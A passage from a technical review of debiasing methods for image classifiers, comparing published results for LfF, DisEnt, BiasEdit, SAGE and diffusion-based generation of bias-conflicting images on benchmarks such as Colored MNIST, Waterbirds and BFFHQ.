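In the DisEnt paper, reducing the exceptions from about 2,500 to 250 while keeping the dataset at full size lowered LfF's accuracy on Type 1 from 58.77% to 35.07%. In Arora and Mazumder's experiment, which also had 90% fewer aligned images, LfF's accuracy was 32.15%. By this comparison, about 24 of the 27 lost points come from the shortage of exceptions and only 3 from the shortage of aligned images. LfF's lead over the vanilla model is small on the reduced dataset mainly because the vanilla model does much better at σ = 5% than at 0.5%.

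For the same reason, the low scores do not support Arora and Mazumder's conclusion that bias has a stronger effect in small datasets. Any classifier learns less from 5,000 images than from 50,000. To separate the effect of bias from that of dataset size, they would have needed a network trained on 5,000 images without the correlation, or separate accuracies for aligned and conflicting test images, and they report neither. At σ = 1% on Type 1, their vanilla model scored higher than Nam and colleagues' did with ten times as much data (25.03% against 20.71%), though the networks again differed.

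The theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* about when a network learns the shortcut first also separates share from number. Its condition is

s × (1 − 2σ) > c

where s is the strength of the shortcut and c that of the class-defining feature. Aligned images push the network towards the shortcut and exceptions push it away, so the net push is proportional to (1 − σ) − σ. The number of images cancels out. But the factor changes only from 0.90 at σ = 5% to 0.98 at σ = 1%, too little to explain the differences on Colored MNIST. The result covers only the start of training, while the number of exceptions probably matters later, when the network either learns from them or memorises them.

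Exceptions remain scarce even when bias labels identify them. *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition* (2024) uses bias labels for the whole training set to make training emphasise the exceptions, and warns that its method may fail when there are extremely few of them.

### Small datasets of real photographs

BAR, the set of actions and places, is small even at full size. The version in the BiasEnsemble paper has 1,775 training images at σ = 1%, of which 14 are bias-conflicting. Lee and colleagues started from a pretrained network and measured accuracy on bias-conflicting images at 70.55% for the vanilla model, 70.16% for LfF and 70.33% for DisEnt. At σ = 5%, with 85 bias-conflicting training images, the scores were 82.53%, 82.95% and 83.13%. Lim and colleagues likewise found no gain from LfF on BAR at either ratio. These results, which come from real photographs and a pretrained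 network, support Arora and Mazumder's finding.

A shortage of exceptions does not always make LfF useless. On Dogs & Cats at σ = 1%, which has 8,117 training images and only 80 exceptions, LfF raised accuracy on conflicting images from 48.06% to 71.72%. Whether LfF helps may depend on its biased network, which must do worse than the vanilla model on exceptions for its losses to reveal them. The next table compares the two models at σ = 1%, using figures from the BiasEnsemble paper. The accuracies are on conflicting images, except for Colored MNIST, where they are on the unbiased test set.

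| Dataset | Training images | Vanilla | LfF's biased network | LfF's gain over vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 55,000 | 51.14 | 15.02 | 25.67 |
| Dogs & Cats | 8,117 | 48.06 | 36.30 | 23.66 |
| BFFHQ | 19,200 | 60.96 | 55.84 | 8.28 |
| BAR | 1,775 | 70.55 | 69.07 | −0.39 |

LfF's gain follows the accuracy gap between the vanilla model and the biased network more closely than the size of the dataset. On BAR, the supposedly biased network recognised actions in unusual places almost as well as the vanilla model, so its losses could hardly be used to identify the exceptions. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the vanilla scores are each run's best, while the biased network's are from the last epoch. But the pattern suggests that a small dataset harms LfF most when the biased network fails to become biased.

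It is less clear that small datasets cause this failure. Lee and colleagues also tested removing images from the biased network's training data on Dogs & Cats. With 20% of the exceptions left, LfF's final accuracy was 79.22% with all the aligned images, 63.86% with 60% of them and 60.78% with 20%. However, removing aligned images also raised the share of exceptions (σ). When they removed 80% of both kinds of image, which kept σ at 1%, accuracy was higher than with the full set (60.78% against 53.10%). But the debiased network still trained on all the images, and the biased network could not memorise exceptions it never saw. Neither would be true of a dataset that is small to begin with.

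### Choosing a small training set from a large one

If surplus aligned images can do harm, removing them should help. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tests this by training an ordinary classifier on a selected tenth of the training images. Selecting them by a single difficulty score does not work well, because an image can be difficult when its bias attribute is unusual or when the object itself is hard to recognise. The method therefore trains two networks on the full dataset and gives each image two scores.

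The first network learns the shortcut. After each epoch, every image receives a new weight:

weight = exp(−loss / median loss)

An image with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, while one with five times that loss gets 0.007. High-loss images, which are mostly exceptions, soon have almost no influence on the network.

The second network learns what the first has missed. The method adds the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's class scores before computing the loss. If the first network is given a landbird on water and assigns "waterbird" a probability of 0.95, this adds −0.05 to the score for waterbird and −3.0 to the score for landbird. The second network then has to score landbird almost 3 higher than waterbird just to make the two classes equally likely, so it must learn from the bird. For a landbird on land, the first network's prediction is already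 right, so the second has little to correct.

Each image's two scores are its average losses in the two networks over all epochs. Average loss serves as a cheap substitute for a memorisation score, which measures how far a network's success on an image depends on having trained on that image. The selection then has two steps:

1. Divide the images into two clusters according to their losses in the first network. Take images from the high-loss cluster, the likely exceptions, until it or the quota runs out.
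2. Fill any remaining places from the low-loss cluster. If the quota is large, take the images with the lowest scores in the second network. If it is small, sort the images by that score into equal bins and draw at random from each, which keeps the selection varied.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. Colored MNIST has σ = 0.5% here, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars. Every row except group DRO uses ordinary training with balanced classes.

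| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 81.15 | 56.61 | 73.15 | 66.00 |
| Random 10% | 62.15 | 1.82 | 65.97 | 51.07 |
| 10% with the largest errors | 88.13 | 52.67 | 35.19 | 28.53 |
| Random 10%, groups balanced using bias labels | 92.67 | 71.68 | 70.14 | 84.00 |
| 10% chosen with the two scores | 91.91 | 83.37 | 79.40 | 84.27 |
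| All images, group DRO with bias labels | 91.40 | 58.66 | 74.07 | 71.33 |

Ordinary training on the chosen tenth beat group DRO on all four datasets, although by only half a point on Waterbirds. It also beat the published scores listed for LfF on Waterbirds (75.2%) and Colored MNIST (77.0%). One score is not enough, because choosing the images with the largest errors (third row) worked well on Waterbirds but was far worse than choosing at random on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B.

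The improvement over random selection probably comes largely from the higher share of exceptions. Waterbirds has 240 exceptions among 4,795 images. A random tenth contains about 24 of them, while a well-chosen tenth can contain all 240, making up half its images. On Colored MNIST, even perfect selection raises σ only from 0.5% to 5%, but worst-group accuracy was almost 27 points higher than with all the images. This agrees with Arora and Mazumder's results on digits, where the same number of exceptions helped more when there were fewer aligned images. However, the selection reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.97% to 92.83%.

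Selection reduces the number of photographs needed for the final training run to 480, but someone still has to collect and label all 4,795, because the method trains both scoring networks on the full set to find its exceptions. Someone with only 480 randomly collected photographs could expect roughly the result in the second row, a worst-group accuracy of 62.15% under ordinary training. Arora and Mazumder also trained their networks without pretraining, whereas experiments on Waterbirds usually start from a network pretrained on a large photograph collection.

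## Whether the benchmarks resemble real bias (2022 to 2026)

In most of the experiments described so far, at least 95% of the training images were bias-aligned. Someone collecting photographs for a new task doesn't know whether their data are this biased. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the benchmarks with datasets that weren't built to be biased, and found that the correlations in those datasets were much weaker and rarer. When they built versions of the benchmarks with similarly mild bias, LfF and DisEnt did far worse than ordinary training.

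### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang and colleagues measure bias separately for each feature, such as a single colour. The bias magnitude of a feature a is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

magnitude of a = Σ P(class) × log [ P(class) / P(class given a) ]

The sum runs over all classes. It is zero if each class makes up the same share of the images with the feature as it does of the whole dataset. In ten-class Colored MNIST at σ = 2%, each colour has a magnitude of about 3.2.

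Bias prevalence is the share of images that have any feature with a magnitude above a chosen threshold. Images without such a feature are bias-neutral, a category missing from the division into aligned and conflicting images. Colored MNIST has no neutral images because every colour is associated with a digit, so its prevalence is 1.

Suppose instead that 10% of photographs show a skateboard and 10% show a ramp. Skateboards appear in 82% of the photographs with a ramp and 2% of those without. The magnitude is 1.24 for a ramp but only 0.08 for no ramp, because most photographs have no skateboard. At a threshold of 0.1, the 90% of photographs without a ramp are neutral, and prevalence is 0.1.

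At this threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 1 in the benchmarks, 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS. COCO is a large collection of photographs from the internet, in which skateboards tend to appear with men. COMPAS is a table of offenders' predicted risk of reoffending, in which the risk level correlates with race. They also proved that, with two classes and a feature with two values, both values can be almost perfectly predictive only if the feature is about as common as its class. Real features and classes seldom match this closely in frequency. Even when they do, the more common value gives little information about the class if the class is rare.

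Two datasets are weak evidence about real bias in general, and one of them contains no images. Prevalence also depends on which attribute the researchers examine, because a photograph that is neutral with respect to gender may still contain another shortcut.

A bias can also be harmful when its magnitude is low. In CelebA's hair-colour task, the training counts give a magnitude of 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women, so prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is 0.42. Yet Sagawa and colleagues' vanilla model classified only 41.1% of the worst group, blond men, correctly. Magnitude averages over classes, and blond men are too rare to affect it much.

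### Why neutral images mislead the biased network

If most images are neutral, LfF's biased network can't use the shortcut to classify them and has to learn what defines the class. Its loss on neutral images then falls, and LfF reduces their weight as if they were bias-aligned. If the loss on a neutral image is 0.02 in the biased network and 0.18 in the debiased one, the weight is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.18) = 0.1. The debiased network therefore learns little from the images that would be most useful for learning the class without interference from the bias.

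Kuang and colleagues tested this with four versions of each dataset. In the first, which is weakly biased, each of the ten colours or corruptions appears with its class half the time. In the second, only one of the ten is biased, but it appears with its class 98% of the time. The third resembles the usual benchmark, with all ten at 98%. The fourth has no correlation between class and colour or corruption. The table gives average percentage accuracy on a balanced test set. "Shuffled" refers to the remedy described below.

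| Dataset | Bias | Vanilla | LfF | LfF, shuffled | DisEnt | DisEnt, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | weak, all colours | 91.73 | 69.74 | 91.15 | 74.93 | 91.38 |
| | strong, one colour | 89.82 | 63.35 | 89.12 | 72.18 | 88.99 |
| | strong, all colours | 53.38 | 64.59 | 68.00 | 67.45 | 70.51 |
| | none | 94.14 | 70.19 | 93.18 | 75.24 | 92.24 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | weak, all corruptions | 64.29 | 55.44 | 62.78 | 56.06 | 61.98 |
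| | strong, one corruption | 65.05 | 54.15 | 63.06 | 54.53 | 61.61 |
| | strong, all corruptions | 35.43 | 39.04 | 41.55 | 39.51 | 42.80 |
| | none | 67.91 | 52.04 | 57.29 | 58.50 | 64.58 |

LfF and DisEnt beat the vanilla model only under the strong bias they were designed for. On Colored MNIST without any bias, LfF scored 24 points lower than the vanilla model. With one biased colour, it was also worse on the bias-conflicting images, at 57.98% against 85.25%, so its lower average accuracy did not come with better resistance to the shortcut. BiasEnsemble reduced the loss on Colored MNIST, where LfF with BiasEnsemble scored 83.53% under weak bias, but gave no consistent benefit on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

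Two further results support the explanation: LfF gave neutral images low weights when one colour was biased, and its accuracy generally rose as more colours became biased. But neutral images can't be the whole explanation, because LfF also lost 22 points on the weakly biased digits. Each colour in that set has a magnitude of about 0.37, above the threshold of 0.1, so by that standard the set has no neutral images. LfF seems to lose accuracy even without neutral images if colour is too unreliable for the biased network to depend on.

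Kuang and colleagues also kept each method's default settings, which earlier researchers had chosen for strong bias. The table therefore shows how the methods perform with those defaults, and better settings might reduce the losses.

### Debias in Destruction

The proposed remedy, Debias in Destruction, removes class features from the biased network's training images by cutting each image into square patches and shuffling them. This destroys the shape of a digit but leaves its colour, so the network can learn only the bias. It can then only guess the class of neutral images, so its loss on them stays high and they keep their weight. The debiased network still trains on intact images.

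The gains are large under mild bias, up to 26 points for LfF on Colored MNIST, but they mostly recover accuracy lost through debiasing. The vanilla model still has the highest average accuracy in every setting with weak, rare or no bias. The clearest advantage over it is on bias-conflicting digits when one colour is biased, where LfF with shuffling reached 90.54% against 85.25%. Under the usual strong bias, shuffling raised LfF's accuracy on Colored MNIST by about 3 points. Most of that came from the bias-aligned tenth of the test set, where digits have their usual colour and accuracy rose from 57.16% to 77.84%. Without shuffling, LfF had overcorrected, since it did worse on these digits than on those with an unusual colour.

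The method's gains depend on the size of the patches it shuffles. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one biased corruption, shuffling patches of size 8 raised LfF's average from 54.15% to 63.06%. With patches of size 2, 4 or 16, or with every pixel moved separately, the average was between 53.69% and 55.43%. Kuang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on this dataset than on digits to objects' textures and colours, which survive shuffling.

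Shuffling requires no knowledge of the bias, but someone must know what defines the class. Shape is irrelevant to hair colour on CelebA, so the team turned the images grey instead of shuffling them. With this change, the worst-group accuracy of *Just Train Twice* rose from 73.13% to 81.63%. Whoever chooses the transformation supplies the kind of outside information that cannot come from images and labels alone, according to Lin and colleagues' theorem.

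### Mild bias in other experiments

Other teams found the same problem but disagree about its size. The weakly biased version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 has σ = 50%, a ratio that two other papers also tested.

| Source | Vanilla | LfF | DisEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 64.29 | 55.44 | 56.06 |
| Jung and colleagues, self-influence | 71.33 | 60.35 | 65.97 |
| Arora and Mazumder, Type 1 | 74.64 | 71.79 | 75.05 |

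LfF scored 9, 11 and 3 points below the vanilla model in the three experiments. DisEnt lost 8 points in one experiment and gained slightly in another. Arora and Mazumder call their data highly balanced because aligned and conflicting images are equally common, but with ten classes the correlation between class and bias disappears only at σ = 90%. Training with their hybrid samples gave 75.12% accuracy, half a point above the vanilla model. They give no margin of error for this test, and their method's rotation pretraining could easily account for the difference. The result suggests that hybrid samples don't hurt accuracy at this ratio.

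Jung and colleagues varied σ over a wider range. At σ = 20%, LfF matched the vanilla model (59.78% and 59.47%). As exceptions became more common, the vanilla model improved steadily, while LfF barely improved, and by σ = 70% LfF was 12 points behind. Fine-tuning the vanilla model with self-influence raised its score by 3.3 points at σ = 20%, made no difference at 30% and lowered it by 0.7 points at 50%. This fine-tuning is a much better trade-off for someone who doesn't know σ, because the possible gain is about as large as the 2.5-point loss on data without bias.

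In their 2022 evaluation study, Lee and colleagues compared methods at σ = 20% on four datasets. The vanilla model beat LfF, DisEnt and BiasEnsemble on three of them:

| Dataset | Vanilla | LfF | DisEnt | LfF with BiasEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 92.77 | 90.76 | 91.97 | 91.32 |
| BFFHQ | 95.47 | 83.59 | 91.04 | 89.60 |
| Waterbirds | 79.23 | 72.94 | 77.22 | 77.95 |
| BAR | 95.05 | 95.61 | 95.61 | 95.05 |

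These data were still biased, since the vanilla model did 5 to 20 points worse on conflicting images than on aligned ones. On BFFHQ, LfF was also less accurate than the vanilla model on conflicting images, at 81.36% against 92.92%. Lee and colleagues tuned every method separately for each dataset and ratio, using bias labels on the validation set, so unsuitable default settings can't explain this.

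### The same method with different scores

Even on strongly biased data, papers disagree about how well a method works. The table compares results for LfF on Colored MNIST at a nominal σ of 0.5%:

| Source | Vanilla | LfF | LfF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | 35.34 | 63.39 | 28.1 |
| DisEnt paper | 35.19 | 52.50 | 17.3 |
| BiaSwap paper | 32.67 | 61.61 | 28.9 |
| Lee and colleagues, evaluation study | 34.61 | 62.01 | 27.4 |
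| CDvG paper | 39.12 | 66.54 | 27.4 |
| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | 43.70 | 60.42 | 16.7 |
| Jung and colleagues, self-influence | 71.76 | 89.06 | 17.3 |

Most of LfF's scores lie between 60% and 67%, so the DisEnt paper's figure looks unusually low. The scores in the last row are much higher, and the vanilla model there beats most of the debiased models in the rows above. A stronger network may be the reason, since Ahn and colleagues also got LfF above 90% with a convolutional network and altered images. The difference can change which model scores higher. At σ = 2%, LfF was 18 points ahead of the vanilla model in Nam and colleagues' experiment but 8 points behind it in Jung and colleagues' (85.74% against 93.87%).

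Waterbirds has the same problem. Kuang and colleagues ran *Just Train Twice* in what they describe as exactly Liu and colleagues' setting. Their vanilla model had a worst-group accuracy of 31%, against 72.6% in the original paper, and *Just Train Twice* reached 65.26%, against 86.7%. Shuffling raised *Just Train Twice*'s accuracy to 82.71%, still below the published score.

Besides undisclosed tuning, Lee and colleagues blame inconsistent datasets and networks. Both differed among four well-known papers, including those on LfF and DisEnt. Only one of the four teams said how it chose its settings, and it used a validation set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, which requires bias labels. Architecture matters even for LfF's biased network, which is not used after training. On BFFHQ, replacing this ResNet-18 with a small three-layer network raised the debiased network's accuracy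 from 73.37% to 80.47%. The small network relied more on gender, so its mistakes were a better guide to which images were bias-conflicting.

The selection rule made an even larger difference on Waterbirds than on Colored MNIST. At σ = 2%, the nine methods in the study averaged 34.43% on conflicting images when Lee and colleagues selected by average validation accuracy, and 54.93% when they selected by their Align-Conflict score. On BFFHQ the two rules differed by at most 3 points. Zhao and colleagues also complain that the LfF and BiaSwap papers do not analyse their settings, although such settings are critical when the bias is unknown. In their own method, if the confidence threshold is too low, the biased networks train on exceptions and fail to find them later. If it is too high, the networks discard difficult aligned images and then wrongly flag them as exceptions.

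### Who still needs bias labels

Papers from 2026 disagree even about which methods need bias labels. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists CnC, a contrastive learning method, as needing none. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) list it as needing them for validation. The first two papers give CnC the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 88.8%, so they put the same result in different categories. CHORD, the method Li and colleagues propose, leads the label-free methods on CelebA with 89.06%. Its lead is 0.3 points if CnC counts as label-free and 4.7 points if it doesn't.

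CHORD uses the validation images, without their bias labels, both to look for exceptions with several pretrained networks and to retrain the classifier's last layer. This still gives it an advantage on Waterbirds, because the validation set there is balanced and CHORD learns from data without the correlation. Someone with only a biased collection would not have such data.

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* is also hard to compare with earlier methods, because it takes their scores from the original papers where possible but uses a vision transformer, a newer type of image network than the ResNets common in earlier work. Li and colleagues found that changing from a ResNet-50 to such a transformer raised the vanilla model's worst-group accuracy from 72.60% to 78.97% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 47.20% to 39.72% on CelebA. Datasets with the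 same name can also differ. Colored MNIST has ten classes in most of this literature, five in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, and two in Jo and colleagues' paper, where a quarter of the labels are also wrong.

Collecting bias labels for validation doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a validation set of 1,000 images at σ = 0.5%, only about five are bias-conflicting, so each one changes the bias-conflicting accuracy by 20 points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept the strong correlation in their validation data, as a hospital with few scans would have to. They found that with so few minority images, they could not choose settings reliably. They argue that earlier papers often validated on sets with plenty of such images and so overestimated how well the methods would work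 in practice.

### The case for artificial benchmarks

Artificial datasets are still useful because their builders know what the bias is, can set its strength exactly, and can measure accuracy on every combination of class and bias attribute. With photographs from the internet, a low score may come from an unknown shortcut, wrong labels or difficult images. The best evidence against LfF under mild bias also comes from artificial data. Kuang and colleagues could test the effect of prevalence because they could change the number of biased colours without changing the digits, which isn't possible with the men and skateboards in COCO.

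An atypical benchmark can also be useful as a stress test, since severe failures do occur in real data. On CheXpert, a set of over 200,000 chest X-rays, Li and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 31.21% for the vanilla model. CHORD raised this to 71.43% but lowered average accuracy from 89.78% to 81.62%. The usual benchmarks are weak because their range is narrow. A method that always assumes strong bias will score well if every test has strong bias in every image.

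Controlled experiments can widen that range by varying label noise as well as σ. Real datasets contain mislabelled images, and many debiasing methods treat these as exceptions because both have high losses. Jo and colleagues changed 10% of the training labels in Waterbirds. The worst-group accuracy of AFR, which gives more weight to images with a high loss, fell from 88.3% to 58.7%. Group DRO's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, despite having bias labels for every training image. Their own method finds exceptions by comparing each training image with a small validation set that has correct classes and bias labels, instead of using the loss. Its accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 89.4%.

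## Making exceptions with pretrained image generators (2024 to 2026)

BiaSwap, CDvG and A2 train their generators on the biased images, so they can recombine what the training set contains but add little new. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a method that recombines parts of existing photographs. A pretrained diffusion model has learned from a much larger collection, so in principle it can add variety that reweighting cannot. For example, if a set of faces contains no young men, the model can still generate them, including in poses, lighting and settings that the set lacks.

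However, the generator has no information about which property is the bias, so a request for more young faces could simply produce more young women. Since 2024, researchers have tried guiding it with example images, captions, names of bias attributes and learned labels for groups of similar images.

### Example images and captions

*DiffInject* (Ko, Jo and colleagues, 2024) selects 10 high-loss images as likely exceptions, in the same way as A2. A diffusion model then regenerates randomly chosen bias-aligned images, blending the features in its narrowest layer with those of a high-loss image. Each new image gets the high-loss image's class label, and the final classifier trains on both the original and new images.

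Later that year, *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2024) replaced the blending with text captions. Its method, DiffuBias, uses a captioning model to write three descriptions of each of the 100 images with the highest loss. It discards captions that contain none of the most frequent words, which should include the class names. A text-to-image diffusion model then generates new images from the remaining captions. Neither the captioning model nor the diffusion model, both pretrained, needs further training.

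The table gives the published accuracies in per cent. The vanilla scores come from the DiffuBias paper, because that paper lists DiffInject's vanilla scores under a different method.

| Dataset | σ | Vanilla | DisEnt | DiffInject | DiffuBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.82 | 36.49 | 28.24 | 30.82 |
| | 5% | 39.42 | 51.88 | 33.11 | 40.93 |
| BFFHQ | 1% | 60.96 | 66.00 | 81.90 | 79.48 |
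| | 5% | 82.88 | 80.68 | 89.90 | 88.31 |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, DiffInject and DiffuBias did much worse than DisEnt, and at σ = 5% DiffInject scored 6 points below the vanilla model. DiffInject often failed to transfer the corruption. The captioning model in DiffuBias tended to name the object and omit the corruption (one caption described a frog sitting on a brown rock), so the generator was not prompted to add blur or noise.

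The gains on BFFHQ look much larger, but the scores being compared may not use the same metric. The vanilla and DisEnt scores match those in the BiasEnsemble paper, which are accuracies on bias-conflicting images, while both newer papers describe their test sets as unbiased. The DiffuBias paper also lists A2 at 77.83% for σ = 0.5%, although An and colleagues reported 56.73% on conflicting images. Averaging 56.73% with about 99% on aligned images gives almost exactly 77.83%. If DiffuBias's score at that ratio, 78.88%, is also such an average, its accuracy on conflicting images could be as low as 59%, about 3 points above the vanilla model.

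Some of the generated faces did not match their labels, and Ko and colleagues suggest that the selection step had wrongly marked ordinary images as exceptions. They cite "young woman" as a caption with a bias-conflicting feature, though young women are the typical case in BFFHQ. Removing the filter hurt accuracy most on BAR, where it fell from 85.23% to 67.66% at σ = 5%. Without the filter, the generator produced images of places with nobody performing the action, so the new images contained the bias attribute but not the class.

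### BiasEdit: naming the bias and editing it

*BiasEdit* looks for the bias attribute itself instead of searching for unusual images. It doesn't need a deliberately biased network or an assumption about which property networks learn first. The method has four steps:

1. A vision-language model lists keywords for every training image, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses".
2. Two statistical tests select one keyword per class as its bias attribute.
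3. An image editor that follows written instructions makes two altered copies of each image. One changes the bias attribute and the other changes the class.
4. An ordinary classifier trains on the originals and both sets of copies.

The first test requires the keyword to make the class more likely:

P(class | keyword) > P(class)

Among the keywords that pass, the method chooses the one with the highest mutual information with the class:

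mutual information = H(class) − H(class | keyword)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and "class" means whether an image belongs to the class in question. Mutual information therefore measures how much uncertainty about the class falls once we know whether the keyword applies.

Suppose a fully biased version of BFFHQ has 1,000 young women and 1,000 old men, and the vision-language model makes occasional mistakes. The table applies both tests to the "young" class, using invented counts.

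| Keyword | Young faces | Old faces | P(young given keyword) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 950 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| man | 10 | 950 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| dress | 200 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| snacks | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0005 |

"Man" is as informative as "woman", because a face with that keyword is almost certainly not young, but it fails the first test. "Snacks" passes the first test perfectly but gives almost no information about the class as a whole. Only "woman" does well on both tests. In the actual experiment on BFFHQ, the first test alone selected "snacks" for young faces and "brazil" for old ones. The second test, mutual information, selected "man" for both when used alone. Together, the two tests selected "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones.

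The editor then makes two edited copies of a photograph of a young woman. One shows a young man and keeps the label "young", and the other shows an old woman and gets the label "old". Both copies are exceptions, and the method can create them even if the original data has none. The final training set is three times as large as the original.

### Results with no exceptions in the training data

The next table shows percentage accuracy after training on fully biased data (σ = 0). The third column gives the best accuracy that any of seven other debiasing methods achieved on conflicting images.

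| Dataset | Vanilla, conflicting | Best other method, conflicting | BiasEdit, conflicting | Vanilla, aligned | BiasEdit, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.56 | 2.88 | 91.28 | 99.96 | 96.62 |
| BFFHQ | 37.96 | 49.13 | 62.46 | 99.32 | 98.93 |
| Dogs & Cats | 20.03 | 40.12 | 59.04 | 97.32 | 96.91 |
| Waterbirds | 21.74 | 63.11 | 58.28 | 95.09 | 91.49 |

BiasEdit nearly removed the colour shortcut on Colored MNIST. On the other three datasets, it raised accuracy on conflicting images by 25 to 39 points, but only to 58–62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on aligned images was still 33 to 38 points higher, so these classifiers still relied on the bias. On Waterbirds, LfF with BiasEnsemble was more accurate than BiasEdit on conflicting images, but it classified only 48.37% of aligned images correctly.

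Checkpoint selection may have favoured BiasEdit. The team held out a fifth of each method's training set for validation, and BiasEdit's training set includes edited exceptions. If its validation set also included them, BiasEdit could have selected a less biased checkpoint than the other methods. This would be a legitimate benefit of synthesis, since it needs no bias labels, but it would come from validating on the edited images, not from training on them. When the team selected every method's checkpoint by accuracy on conflicting test images, BiasEdit still had the highest average accuracy over aligned and conflicting images on all four datasets.

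The larger training set explains little of the gain. When the team randomly reduced it to its original size, the average over aligned and conflicting images fell by about 5 points on Dogs & Cats and by no more than 1.3 on the other datasets. The ablation below, which uses the same average, separates the two kinds of edit and also tests images generated from captions, much as in DiffuBias.

| Images added | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
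|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.26 | 68.64 | 58.67 | 58.42 |
| Bias edits | 94.40 | 78.93 | 73.38 | 66.87 |
| Class edits | 63.10 | 75.46 | 68.97 | 72.02 |
| Both kinds of edit | 93.95 | 80.70 | 77.98 | 74.88 |
| Images generated from captions | 69.05 | 62.02 | 61.79 | 62.02 |

Caption-based images were much less useful than edits, and on BFFHQ they lowered accuracy by more than 6 points. This complicates the argument for outside variety. A caption leaves out much of what the original photograph shows, such as the pose and camera angle, so the new image differs from the training data in many ways. An edit preserves most of the photograph, so it adds less variety but makes the intended change easier to learn from.

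BiasEdit also handled two biases at once. On a version of CelebA where smiling people were mostly young women, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.90% to 63.41%. The gain was smaller on web photographs of doctors and nurses, where accuracy rose from 43.98% to 53.08% on conflicting images and fell from 92.42% to 88.34% on aligned images.

### When the selected keyword defines the class

Both tests look for keywords that correlate with the class, so they can also pick out properties that define it. The only safeguard is that BiasEdit excludes the class's own name, so it would reject "old" as a bias attribute for old faces, but not "wrinkles".

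If the vision-language model listed "wrinkles" for 980 of the 1,000 old faces in the earlier example and for 5 of the young ones, the mutual information between "wrinkles" and the label would be 0.91 bits, more than the 0.82 bits for "man". BiasEdit would then use the editor to remove an old man's wrinkles but keep the label "old". The classifier would learn from these images to ignore one of the main signs of age.

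The published keywords suggest that this risk is realistic. On Colored MNIST at σ = 1% and 5%, the three highest-ranked keywords were "red", "black" and "circle" for the digit 0, and "orange", "black" and "thin" for the digit 1. "Circle" and "thin" describe the shapes of the digits. Colour ranked first, but the ranking depends partly on how consistently the vision-language model mentions each property, which is unrelated to whether the property is a bias.

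Lin and colleagues' theorem explains why counting alone cannot solve the problem. The pretrained models provide outside knowledge for naming and editing the attributes, but the choice between "man" and "wrinkles" still depends only on how often each appears with the class label. BiasEdit does, however, produce a short list of words that a person can check before any editing begins. The top-ranked keyword was the intended kind of attribute on all four benchmarks, including "forest" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

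### SAGE: generating more of the rare clusters

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, don't name the bias at all. They assume that it is visually prominent enough for images of the same class to form separate clusters according to their bias attribute. Waterbirds photographed in forests, for example, should end up apart from those on lakes. The method works as follows:

1. Convert every training image into a feature vector with CLIP, and cluster the vectors separately within each class. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters.
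2. Give each cluster an invented word, or token, and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce the cluster's images from a prompt containing the class name and this token.
3. Merge clusters of the same class if their learned tokens are very similar.
4. Generate as many new images as there are real ones, favouring small clusters, and train an ordinary classifier on both.
5. Generate a second, much smaller set with the same number of images for every merged cluster, and use it to retrain only the classifier's last layer.

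In the second step, the class name already represents what all waterbirds have in common, so the token has to represent what is particular to the cluster, often its background. When Luo and colleagues kept the class name fixed and changed the token, the background changed in their Waterbirds examples and the person's gender changed in their CelebA examples. Fine-tuning changes only the token vectors and a small set of added weights.

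The fourth step uses inverse-density sampling, in which a cluster's weight is inversely proportional to its size N:

weight of cluster k = (1 / N_k) / (sum of 1 / N_j over all clusters)

Suppose a class has one cluster of 95 images and another of 5. The inverse sizes are 0.0105 and 0.2, which normalise to weights of 0.05 and 0.95. Of 100 generated images, about 5 would belong to the large cluster and 95 to the small one, giving each a total of 100. SAGE first merges clusters, then calculates the weights across all classes together. On Waterbirds, the rare clusters included one of landbirds on water and one of waterbirds on land, with 25 images each. A cluster may also be rare because of an unusual pose or unusual lighting, and SAGE has no way to separate such clusters from bias-conflicting ones.

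The last step relies on an earlier finding that an ordinary network often learns the features that define the class, even if its last layer mostly uses the shortcut. Retraining that layer on balanced data changes which features it uses. Balancing the data normally requires bias labels, but SAGE uses its clusters instead.

### What the generated images add

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. "Best other method" is the highest score that Luo and colleagues list for any other method that does not use bias labels.

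| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Vanilla, last layer retrained on real images balanced by cluster | 80.8 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
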